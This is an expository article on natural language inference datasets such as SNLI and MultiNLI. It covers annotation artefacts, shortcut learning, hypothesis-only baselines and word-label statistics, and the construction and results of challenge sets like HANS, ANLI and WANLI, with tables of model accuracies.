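# HANS, ANLI and WANLI: building natural language inference tests that expose shortcuts in language models

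## Natural language inference and how models learn shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI), still also known by its older name, recognising textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, traces the use of such problems for testing computer programs back to FraCaS, a set of about 350 that linguists wrote by hand between 1993 and 1996. The task appeals to researchers partly because so many practical tasks involve it. For example, to answer the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?", a program may have to recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars.

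By the late 2010s, language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, scored well on the standard NLI datasets. They did so partly by using shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label on most examples in a dataset but aren't a valid way to infer it. One such cue is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Researchers released HANS and ANLI in 2019 and WANLI in 2022 to expose or counter these shortcuts.

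### What counts as entailment

The instructions for SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus, contain one example for each label (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). All three examples use the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise. The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may be fully grown and may not be chasing anything. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

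These labels follow a looser standard than logical entailment. In linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every model in which the first is true. NLI inherited its rule from a contest that PASCAL, a European research network, held in 2005. The organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, explain in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it, using ordinary background knowledge. They told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. One text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The pair is labelled "true", although he could in theory have been wounded in the shootout and died the next year.

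*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this everyday standard "entailment by democracy" and distinguishes it from two stricter notions. Formal entailment must hold however the non-logical words are reinterpreted. Semantic entailment keeps their meanings fixed, so "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight", even though the inference can fail when other adjectives replace "thin" and "overweight". The everyday standard accepts both kinds of entailment, as well as inferences that rely on what a speaker merely suggests or on general knowledge of the world.

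In practice, annotators apply the entailment label even more loosely. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), they tend to choose entailment when the hypothesis adds only a little to the premise, or when the two involve the same noun phrases, even if the hypothesis does not strictly follow. Their labels therefore lean slightly towards those that a crude count of shared words would give. Recent instructions have not solved this problem. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asks annotators whether the hypothesis is "definitely true given the premise" but leaves them to decide how much doubt "definitely" allows.

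Annotators must also decide whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if there was one boat, and is neutral if there were two. If annotators always assume a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about somebody's sandwich at lunch. If they never assume it, only broad universal statements can contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues reduced but did not entirely remove the problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

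### How crowdworkers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

The RTE datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues built SNLI by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption without the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 caption pairs. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four other workers then labelled each pair. A label became official if at least three of the five people, including the original writer, chose it. This happened for 98% of these pairs, though all five people agreed on only 58%.

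*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) applied the same method to a wider range of English. The captions in SNLI describe concrete scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility, and the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on it. The new corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise, one of 387 workers wrote a sentence that was "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". Only five of the genres occur in the training data. The "matched" half of the test set comes from those five, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five.

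The method's advantages are that every example comes with a label and the three labels are equally common. But writers start from the label and have to find a sentence to fit it, for one premise after another, and the quickest way is to use a recipe that works on almost any premise. They can write an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one or by deleting something. For a contradiction, they can add "not" or say that the person in the photo is asleep. For a neutral sentence, they can supply a motive. One SNLI worker, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, wrote, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."

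Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, catalogued these recipes and traced some of them to the instructions. The two-dogs example in the instructions swaps "dogs" for "animals", drops the number, mentions the outdoors and adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and workers apparently followed it. Such habits leave regularities in a dataset, called annotation artefacts. In SNLI they were strong enough for a classifier that never saw the premises to label about two thirds of the test set correctly. These regularities can arise even if every example, including those about the woman and her sticks, is labelled correctly, because the dataset as a whole can still over-represent a few ways of being entailed, contradicted or neutral.

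Some habits belong to individual writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, 2019) gave a model the identity of each example's writer as an extra input, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. The effect was weaker than in the two question-answering datasets they also studied. The model had difficulty identifying MultiNLI's most productive writers from their sentences, and training it on some of a writer's examples hardly changed its accuracy on the rest. Geva and colleagues attributed this to MultiNLI's size and its more even spread of work across writers. The habits that matter most in MultiNLI are therefore probably the ones that the whole workforce shared.

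### Fine-tuning and chance accuracy

Most NLI results from 2018 to the early 2020s come from fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on the labelled examples of one task. The model that established the pattern was Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it on books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. For NLI they then fed in premise and hypothesis as one sequence and took the vector *h* that the model computes for a special marker at the start. One new layer, a matrix *W* with a row for each label, turns that vector into probabilities:

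p = softmax(hWᵀ), with loss = −log p(correct label).

Training lowers the loss by adjusting *W* and every parameter of the pretrained model. After three passes over the data, the larger version of BERT reached 86.7% on the matched half of MultiNLI. The loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a model that relies on a shared word incurs the same loss as one that relies on the meaning of the sentence if both give that label the same probability.

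Fine-tuning has since become optional with large language models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama and Mistral models by putting a few solved examples in the prompt and taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Without solved examples, the models did poorly on nearly all the NLI datasets in the study.

An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three labels and half the time with two, regardless of how often each label appears in the test. Always giving the most common label can score higher. On SNLI and MultiNLI, this scores only 34.3% and about 36%, because the labels are nearly balanced. If neutral and contradiction are merged into "not entailed", always giving that label scores 66% on SNLI. HANS also has two labels, but in equal numbers, so its baseline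 is 50%. A score of 70% is therefore 20 points above the baseline on HANS but only 4 points above it on two-label SNLI. ANLI's test sets are balanced across three labels, so their baseline is 33%. In WANLI, 2,397 of the 5,000 test pairs are neutral, so always answering "neutral" scores 48%.

### Why the usual test set misses a shortcut

An in-distribution test set consists of examples collected in the same way as the training examples. The SNLI and MultiNLI test sets are in-distribution because the same pool of workers wrote all the pairs from the same instructions, and the corpus builders then set some aside for testing. Testing on these pairs can detect a model that has memorised its training data, particularly as no premise appears in both sets, but it cannot detect a shortcut. If a rule gives the right label for 90% of the pairs these workers write, it will be right on about 90% of both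 the training and test sets, so a model that has learned it looks competent on both.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes were moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. Testing it on any number of additional pictures with the original layout would not have revealed this.

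MultiNLI's mismatched half is only a partial remedy, because it takes premises from new genres but keeps the same workers and three-sentence procedure. The workers' writing habits carried over almost intact. BERT scored 85.9% on the mismatched half, against 86.7% on the matched half, and the classifier that saw no premises lost less than two points.

A model can label a sentence pair correctly by using a shortcut, as an example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) shows. The premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge." The correct label is entailment, which a reader finds by working out who paid whom. A model could also find it with a cruder rule that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis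 no longer follows, but the rule still answers "entailment" because the premise still contains all the hypothesis's words. The two premises consist of the same words, so no model that ignores word order can tell them apart.

(Whether the swapped pair is neutral or a contradiction is debatable. The actor might have paid the judge on some other occasion, though the premise suggests otherwise. McCoy and colleagues avoided such disputes by using only two labels.)

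Crowdworkers wrote many examples that fit the crude rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of its words. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI take all their words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. MultiNLI showed a similar trend. If the three labels are equally common, the rule is right on roughly 96% of the SNLI pairs to which it applies. Deleting words is an easy way to write an entailed sentence, while rearranging the same words into something false takes more thought, and few workers did it.

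A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match the labels on examples of a certain kind, but not which rule produced them. The rule matters when people use the model on other text. For instance, a model that checks whether a summary is faithful to its source needs to catch sentences with the roles reversed. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the same shortcut pattern in newer models. It tests eight large language models on sentences with whole classes of words removed or the word order disturbed, and all eight show the pattern on items new to them.

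### Three ways to build a harder test

A better test needs examples on which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, and researchers have obtained them in three ways. To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues named the shortcuts they suspected, wrote sentence templates in which each one fails, and filled the templates from a fixed vocabulary. For ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave people a premise and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a particular model would get wrong. The writers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try again. Other people checked the successful attempts, and a stronger model replaced the first in the next round. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had the language model GPT-3 generate new pairs modelled on difficult MultiNLI examples and used a second model to select which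 to keep. People then labelled the selected pairs and occasionally revised them.

ANLI, HANS and WANLI are adversarial to different degrees. ANLI is fully adversarial, because people write examples to fool a live model and only those that succeed can enter the test set. The BERT model used in the first round therefore scores zero on that round's test. HANS targets a suspected rule rather than a particular model. Madaan and colleagues class it as adversarial alongside ANLI, but no model was used to choose its sentences, and a model that does not use the suspected shortcuts has no particular reason to fail. Liu and colleagues describe their method for WANLI as "*collaborative*, rather than *adversarial*", and nobody in it tries to make a model fail. Selection still depended on a model, a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The pairs kept were those on which its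 predictions had shifted most during training, whether or not it ended up with the right answer.

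## Finding shortcuts in an existing dataset

Building a harder test first requires finding the shortcuts in the existing data. An auditor can start with the data by training a classifier on hypotheses alone and counting how often words appear with each label. The next step is to alter examples and see how trained models respond. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, also treats studying data separately from studying models. The separation matters because a dataset can contain a cue that a model trained on it doesn't use.

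### Training a classifier on hypotheses alone

For a hypothesis-only baseline, the auditor deletes the premises, trains an ordinary text classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and tests it on the hypotheses of the test set. The classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label (the majority baseline), because the correct label depends on the premise. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool." This hypothesis follows from a premise about two boys swimming there, is neutral if the premise describes two girls playing basketball, and is false if the swimmers are two women.

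Three papers from 2018 reported that classifiers did much better. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of individual words under each label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, adapted InferSent, a neural network for NLI, to encode only the hypothesis. The table gives their accuracies, with the majority baselines in brackets.

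| Paper | Classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | 63.3% (34.3%) | not tested | not tested |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | 67.0% (34.3%) | 53.9% (35.4%) | 52.3% (35.2%) |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent | 69.0% (34.3%) | 55.5% (35.5%) | 55.2% (35.2%) |

(Poliak and colleagues used MultiNLI's development set, as they had no direct access to the test labels.)

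Later models give similar figures on SNLI and a higher one on MultiNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% for ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, trained on SNLI hypotheses. This is lower than fastText's score seven years earlier. On MultiNLI, however, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) got 61.7% with a version of Google's T5 model, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. On WANLI, their best hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by only 7.4 points. Because scores depend on the classifier, a hypothesis-only score is a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, and it is worth trying more than one classifier.

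Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. One of the four exceptions was SICK, on which Tsuchiya also found no gain. SICK draws on the same kind of photo captions as SNLI, but its builders derived the sentences with hand-written rules instead of asking crowdworkers to write them. Tsuchiya suspects that this explains why the results on the two datasets differ.

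A gain over the baseline isn't always due to an artefact, though. In a dataset about the properties of people and things in a sentence, the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. Both answers follow from what the words mean, so no premise was needed.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent. In SNLI, "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" point to entailment, "tall" and "sad" to neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction. "Cat" points to contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs. In MultiNLI, "some" and "various" point to entailment, "because" and "popular" to neutral, and "never" and "nothing" to contradiction.

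None of SNLI's top five contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so a classifier needs many such cues to reach 67% accuracy. Hypothesis length is another cue. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

Deleting the examples that the baseline gets right doesn't solve the problem, because it can create new artefacts. If a dataset builder removes every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no", for instance, the word will then occur only in entailed and neutral hypotheses.

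### Testing single words against labels

A ranking by mutual information needs some arbitrary cut-off for rare words, because a word that occurs only once always has a perfect record with one label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cut-off with a significance test. If a word carries no information and the three labels are equally common, each label should accompany it a third of the time. For a word that occurs *n* times, and whose occurrences carry a given label in a proportion *p* of cases, the test statistic is

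z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n).

The denominator is the standard deviation that *p* would have by chance. If a word occurs in 900 examples, of which 540 are contradictions, *p* is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.016, and *z* is about 17. If the word occurred in only ten examples, six of them contradictions, *p* would be the same but *z* would be about 1.8, which chance could easily produce.

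Testing every word in a vocabulary will produce some large *z* values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, which raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. A great many words still exceeded it. "For" and "to" were the words most strongly associated with neutral, and "there" was the word most strongly associated with entailment. A ranking by mutual information misses such words because it depends only on *p* when the labels are balanced, and *p* for these words is close to a third. A word that occurs 90,000 times crosses the *z* threshold when *p* is just 34.1%.

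A high *z* thus shows that a skew exists, but the skew may be small. Román Jaimes counted pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's training data. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, which gives a *z* above 30. Yet a model that answered "contradiction" whenever it found "in the" would usually be wrong. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and has a *z* of about 60. An auditor should report *p* and *n* alongside *z*.

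Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove a skew. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer and two labels. The writer thinks up examples in which some word goes equally often with both labels, but discards a fraction *r* of those that pair it with the first label and thinks up new ones instead. Of the examples with that word that survive, the proportion with the second label is

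(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

A writer who discards a fifth of them produces a proportion of 56%, regardless of the dataset's size. More examples only make the skew easier to detect.

### Altering examples and watching the predictions

The third procedure needs a trained model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that alter an example. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, so the model's prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that flips the label, so the prediction should flip too.

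In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested how models respond when a single word or short phrase changes. They wrote a program that made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. A synonym gives an entailed hypothesis, as when a "very sad" girl becomes "very unhappy". A word that excludes the original gives a contradiction, as when a man's saxophone becomes an electric guitar. All the replacement words already occurred in SNLI's training data. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and the final test had 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so people found the new pairs easier.

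Three neural networks trained on SNLI scored between 22 and 33 points lower on these pairs than on SNLI's own test set. The best of them, ESIM, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%. The majority baseline, which always answers "contradiction", scores 87%, more than any model in the study, because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions.

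One explanation for these failures is that the models treated shared words as a sign of entailment. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, so this shortcut would miss the contradictions. Glockner and colleagues suspected that it also explained the high scores on synonyms, from 86% to nearly 100%. The models also had not learned enough about particular words. ESIM labelled 40.2% of pairs correctly when their two words had never appeared together in a training contradiction, and 98.5% when they had done so at least 100 times. All three networks did well on colours and very badly on ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th".

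Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with a strong model's mistakes. Of 100 errors on matched MultiNLI examples, they attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation words, and could find no cause for 26. They then built tests for the main types of error by program. Competence tests use antonyms and simple arithmetic, and a noise test adds spelling mistakes. Distraction tests add a phrase that is true in all circumstances and so leaves the relation between premise and hypothesis as it was:

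- To reduce word overlap, they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- To introduce a negation word, they added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- To lengthen the premise, they added "and true is true" to it five times.

These sentences are odd, but people coped with them. Annotators' labels agreed with the original ones on 91% of the word-overlap examples.

All six models in the study lost accuracy on every test, and none did better than guessing on arithmetic. The accuracy of the model whose errors inspired the tests fell from 74.2% on ordinary matched examples to 47.2% with the first phrase and 39.5% with the negation phrase.

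The models' errors on the negation test had little to do with negation. If "not" had caused them, the models should have labelled more pairs as contradictions, but they labelled more as neutral. Naik and colleagues think the other added words, "false", "is" and "true", caused the errors by making the hypothesis less similar to the premise. It is hard to alter one cue in a sentence without altering another, so an auditor should look at which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

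### Whether every correlation is a fault

Gardner and colleagues conclude from their statistics that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious, including those that seem reasonable. They argue that researchers should treat language understanding as a competency problem, which they define as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label by itself. The word "amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't rely on it alone. On this view, the correlation reflects how people write reviews and can't show whether a machine understands them.

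Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats harmless correlations like harmful ones. Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, 40% praise pizza, 10% criticise it, 40% criticise sushi and 10% praise it. The word "pizza" then predicts praise 80% of the time, but replacing it with "sushi" in a review leaves the sentiment unchanged. This correlation is dangerous because other reviewers may prefer sushi. "Delicious" also predicts praise, but replacing it with "disappointing" does change the sentiment. "Delicious" would be uninformative only if people wrote that food wasn't delicious as often as they wrote that it was. Real text almost never has this balance, so the test will flag harmless words along with harmful ones. Even if no single word predicted the label, changing "was" to "wasn't" would still flip it. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the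 task can show which correlations are a threat.

Negation, the most famous cue in NLI, is one of the difficult cases. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give a premise in which a differential compounds to a hefty sum and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow." The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but would not if "not" were removed. A model therefore has to take account of "not" to get the answer right, but should not rely on it alone. Joshi and colleagues call such a feature necessary but not sufficient, and put word overlap in the same class. An invariance test that deleted "not" and required the same prediction would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer.

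Eisenstein, like Joshi and colleagues, makes the stronger argument about what a flagged word means. The *z* statistic flags words that may be shortcuts, and a person has to decide which ones are. But the standard Gardner and colleagues propose is still useful for building tests. If no single word in a test predicts the label, a model can't pass by counting words, whether the original correlation was an accident of crowdsourcing or an ordinary fact about English.

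### From a cue in the data to a model that uses it

A model trained on data full of cues does not necessarily depend on them. Román Jaimes, though, considers any SNLI accuracy between 33.3% and the hypothesis-only score of 61.6% likely to rest on spurious correlations. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. DIIN, the best of three models trained on full SNLI pairs, scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that DIIN benefits from the cues. However, it still scored far above chance on pairs where the cues had misled a classifier, and the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too.

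Other researchers removed the premise from the input of models trained on full pairs. When Tsuchiya replaced every premise word with a symbol for an unknown word, one network still labelled 66.0% of the easy pairs correctly, though the most common label accounts for only 37% of them. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

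Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used natural sentences. They argue that a model trained only on hypotheses has to rely on shortcuts, but a model trained on full pairs may still learn the task properly. To test whether models trained on full pairs use the premise, they took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," they moved the girl in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

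A RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI pairs scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Its average over all six was about 73%, compared with 91% on the normal test set. A word-counting model scored 16% on the whole set. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that they do. Their title slightly overstates the case, because RoBERTa used the premise but the hypothesis alone still influenced its answers.

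Elazar and colleagues automated the idea and reached a less reassuring result. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the prediction changed. It should nearly always change to neutral, because the new premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis. Fine-tuned models changed between 97% and 100% of their predictions on RTE, but only between 47% and 82% on MultiNLI, depending on the model.

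The method doesn't work on SNLI, where two random captions often seem to describe the same man or woman. In a sample of 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were truly neutral. The strength of the cue in the data also didn't predict how much a model used it. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, a model given only part of the input did very well, yet models trained on the full input changed nearly all their answers after a swap.

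All of these checks can miss some shortcuts, such as word overlap. Neither a hypothesis-only baseline nor a count of single words can detect overlap, because it is a relation between two sentences. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relied entirely on overlap could do almost perfectly on the swapping test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. To show that a model relies on overlap, a researcher needs non-entailed pairs with matching words, like the one in which the actor and the judge swap roles.

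Test results depend heavily on which pairs are chosen. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested it on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. It scored 93.6% on pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% on pairs from HANS, which often depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive.

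## HANS: test sentences built from templates to break a named shortcut

HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, is a challenge set, a test built so that a model with a suspected weakness will fail it. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI treated shared words as proof of entailment. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them.

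### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues call the suspected shortcuts heuristics. Each one is a rule for when to answer "entailment":

- The lexical overlap heuristic is the crude rule that fails on "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge": a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words, in any order.
- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."
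- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept."

Each rule is a special case of the one before. A clause of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run uses only words from the premise, so a model that follows the overlap heuristic will get all three pairs wrong. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic can get the second pair right, because "the actor danced" is not a unit of its premise, where the subject of "danced" is "the doctor near the actor".

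On MultiNLI, the three heuristics usually give the right answer. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right on 89% of the pairs to which it applies. The subsequence heuristic is right on 95% (1,274 pairs support it and 72 contradict it), as is the constituent heuristic (1,004 and 58). Each heuristic's counts include the pairs counted for the narrower ones. The training set has 392,702 pairs, so a model could get all 261 exceptions wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

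In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. Other exceptions are better counterexamples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues thought that such pairs were too rare to discourage a model from learning the heuristics, and expected other crowdsourced datasets to have too few of them as well.

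### From a template to a sentence pair

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. One of the templates that contradict the subsequence heuristic is:

The N₁ P the N₂ V. ↛ The N₂ V.

N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb, and the crossed arrow means "does not entail". Filling the slots with "senator", "near", "lawyer" and "danced" gives the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced." The hypothesis repeats the last three words of the premise, so a model using the heuristic predicts "entailment". But in the premise the senator danced, and the lawyer may or may not have. The label is the same whatever words fill the slots, so nobody had to label the pairs one by one.

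The supporting templates use similar constructions. For example, "The authors called the judges near the doctor" entails "The authors called the judges." A model therefore can't pass by rejecting every hypothesis whose premise contains a phrase like "near the doctor".

Templates can introduce cues of their own, and McCoy and colleagues guarded against several. If a template for swapping subject and object produced "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without using the premise. To prevent this, they used a core vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every transitive verb, so HANS is full of actors, judges, senators and tourists who see, call and thank each other. When a template needed other words, the researchers chose them by hand.

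McCoy and colleagues also tried to avoid testing models on uses of a verb that were rare in the training data. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only infer this if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed". They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

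The three categories share no examples, even though the heuristics overlap. In the overlap category, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence category, it is never a constituent of the premise. Without this separation, one of the narrower heuristics might have caused a failure in the overlap category.

HANS has only two labels, so McCoy and colleagues had to convert the answers of models trained on three. They took the label with the highest probability and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first can give a different answer. If a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the first method yields entailment and the second non-entailment. In practice the choice made little difference, because the models nearly always gave more than half the probability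 to one label. Merging the two labels before training didn't help the models.

### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads each sentence in order, and SPINN combines each sentence's words phrase by phrase, following a parse tree given as input. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT. The table gives their accuracy on the MultiNLI test set and on the six parts of HANS, each with 5,000 pairs.

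| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

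Averaged over the six parts, DA, ESIM and SPINN score between 50% and 51%, and BERT scores 55%. The first three models answered "entailment" almost every time, so they scored close to 100% on the entailed pairs and close to 0% on the others. Random guessing would also average about 50%, but it would score about 50% on every part.

Even an overall score well above 50% can mislead. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on MultiNLI, and these averaged 74.5% on HANS. On the non-entailed pairs, however, the models scored 80.5% for overlap, 40.7% for constituents and only 30.2% for subsequences. Reports of HANS results should therefore give accuracy separately for each label within each heuristic.

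Scores near zero are strong evidence of a systematic error, because a model that simply handled unusual sentences badly would make mistakes on both labels. They do not quite prove that overlap causes the error, because every pair in HANS has complete overlap. A model that answered "entailment" to all short, simple sentences would get the same results. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) compares NLI pairs with different degrees of overlap. BERT and RoBERTa were strongly biased towards entailment when the overlap was complete, but showed no notable bias when it was between 80% and 100%.

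McCoy and colleagues also broke down the results by template. The next table gives an example of each of the 15 non-entailed types, with BERT's accuracy on that type.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
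| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
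| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
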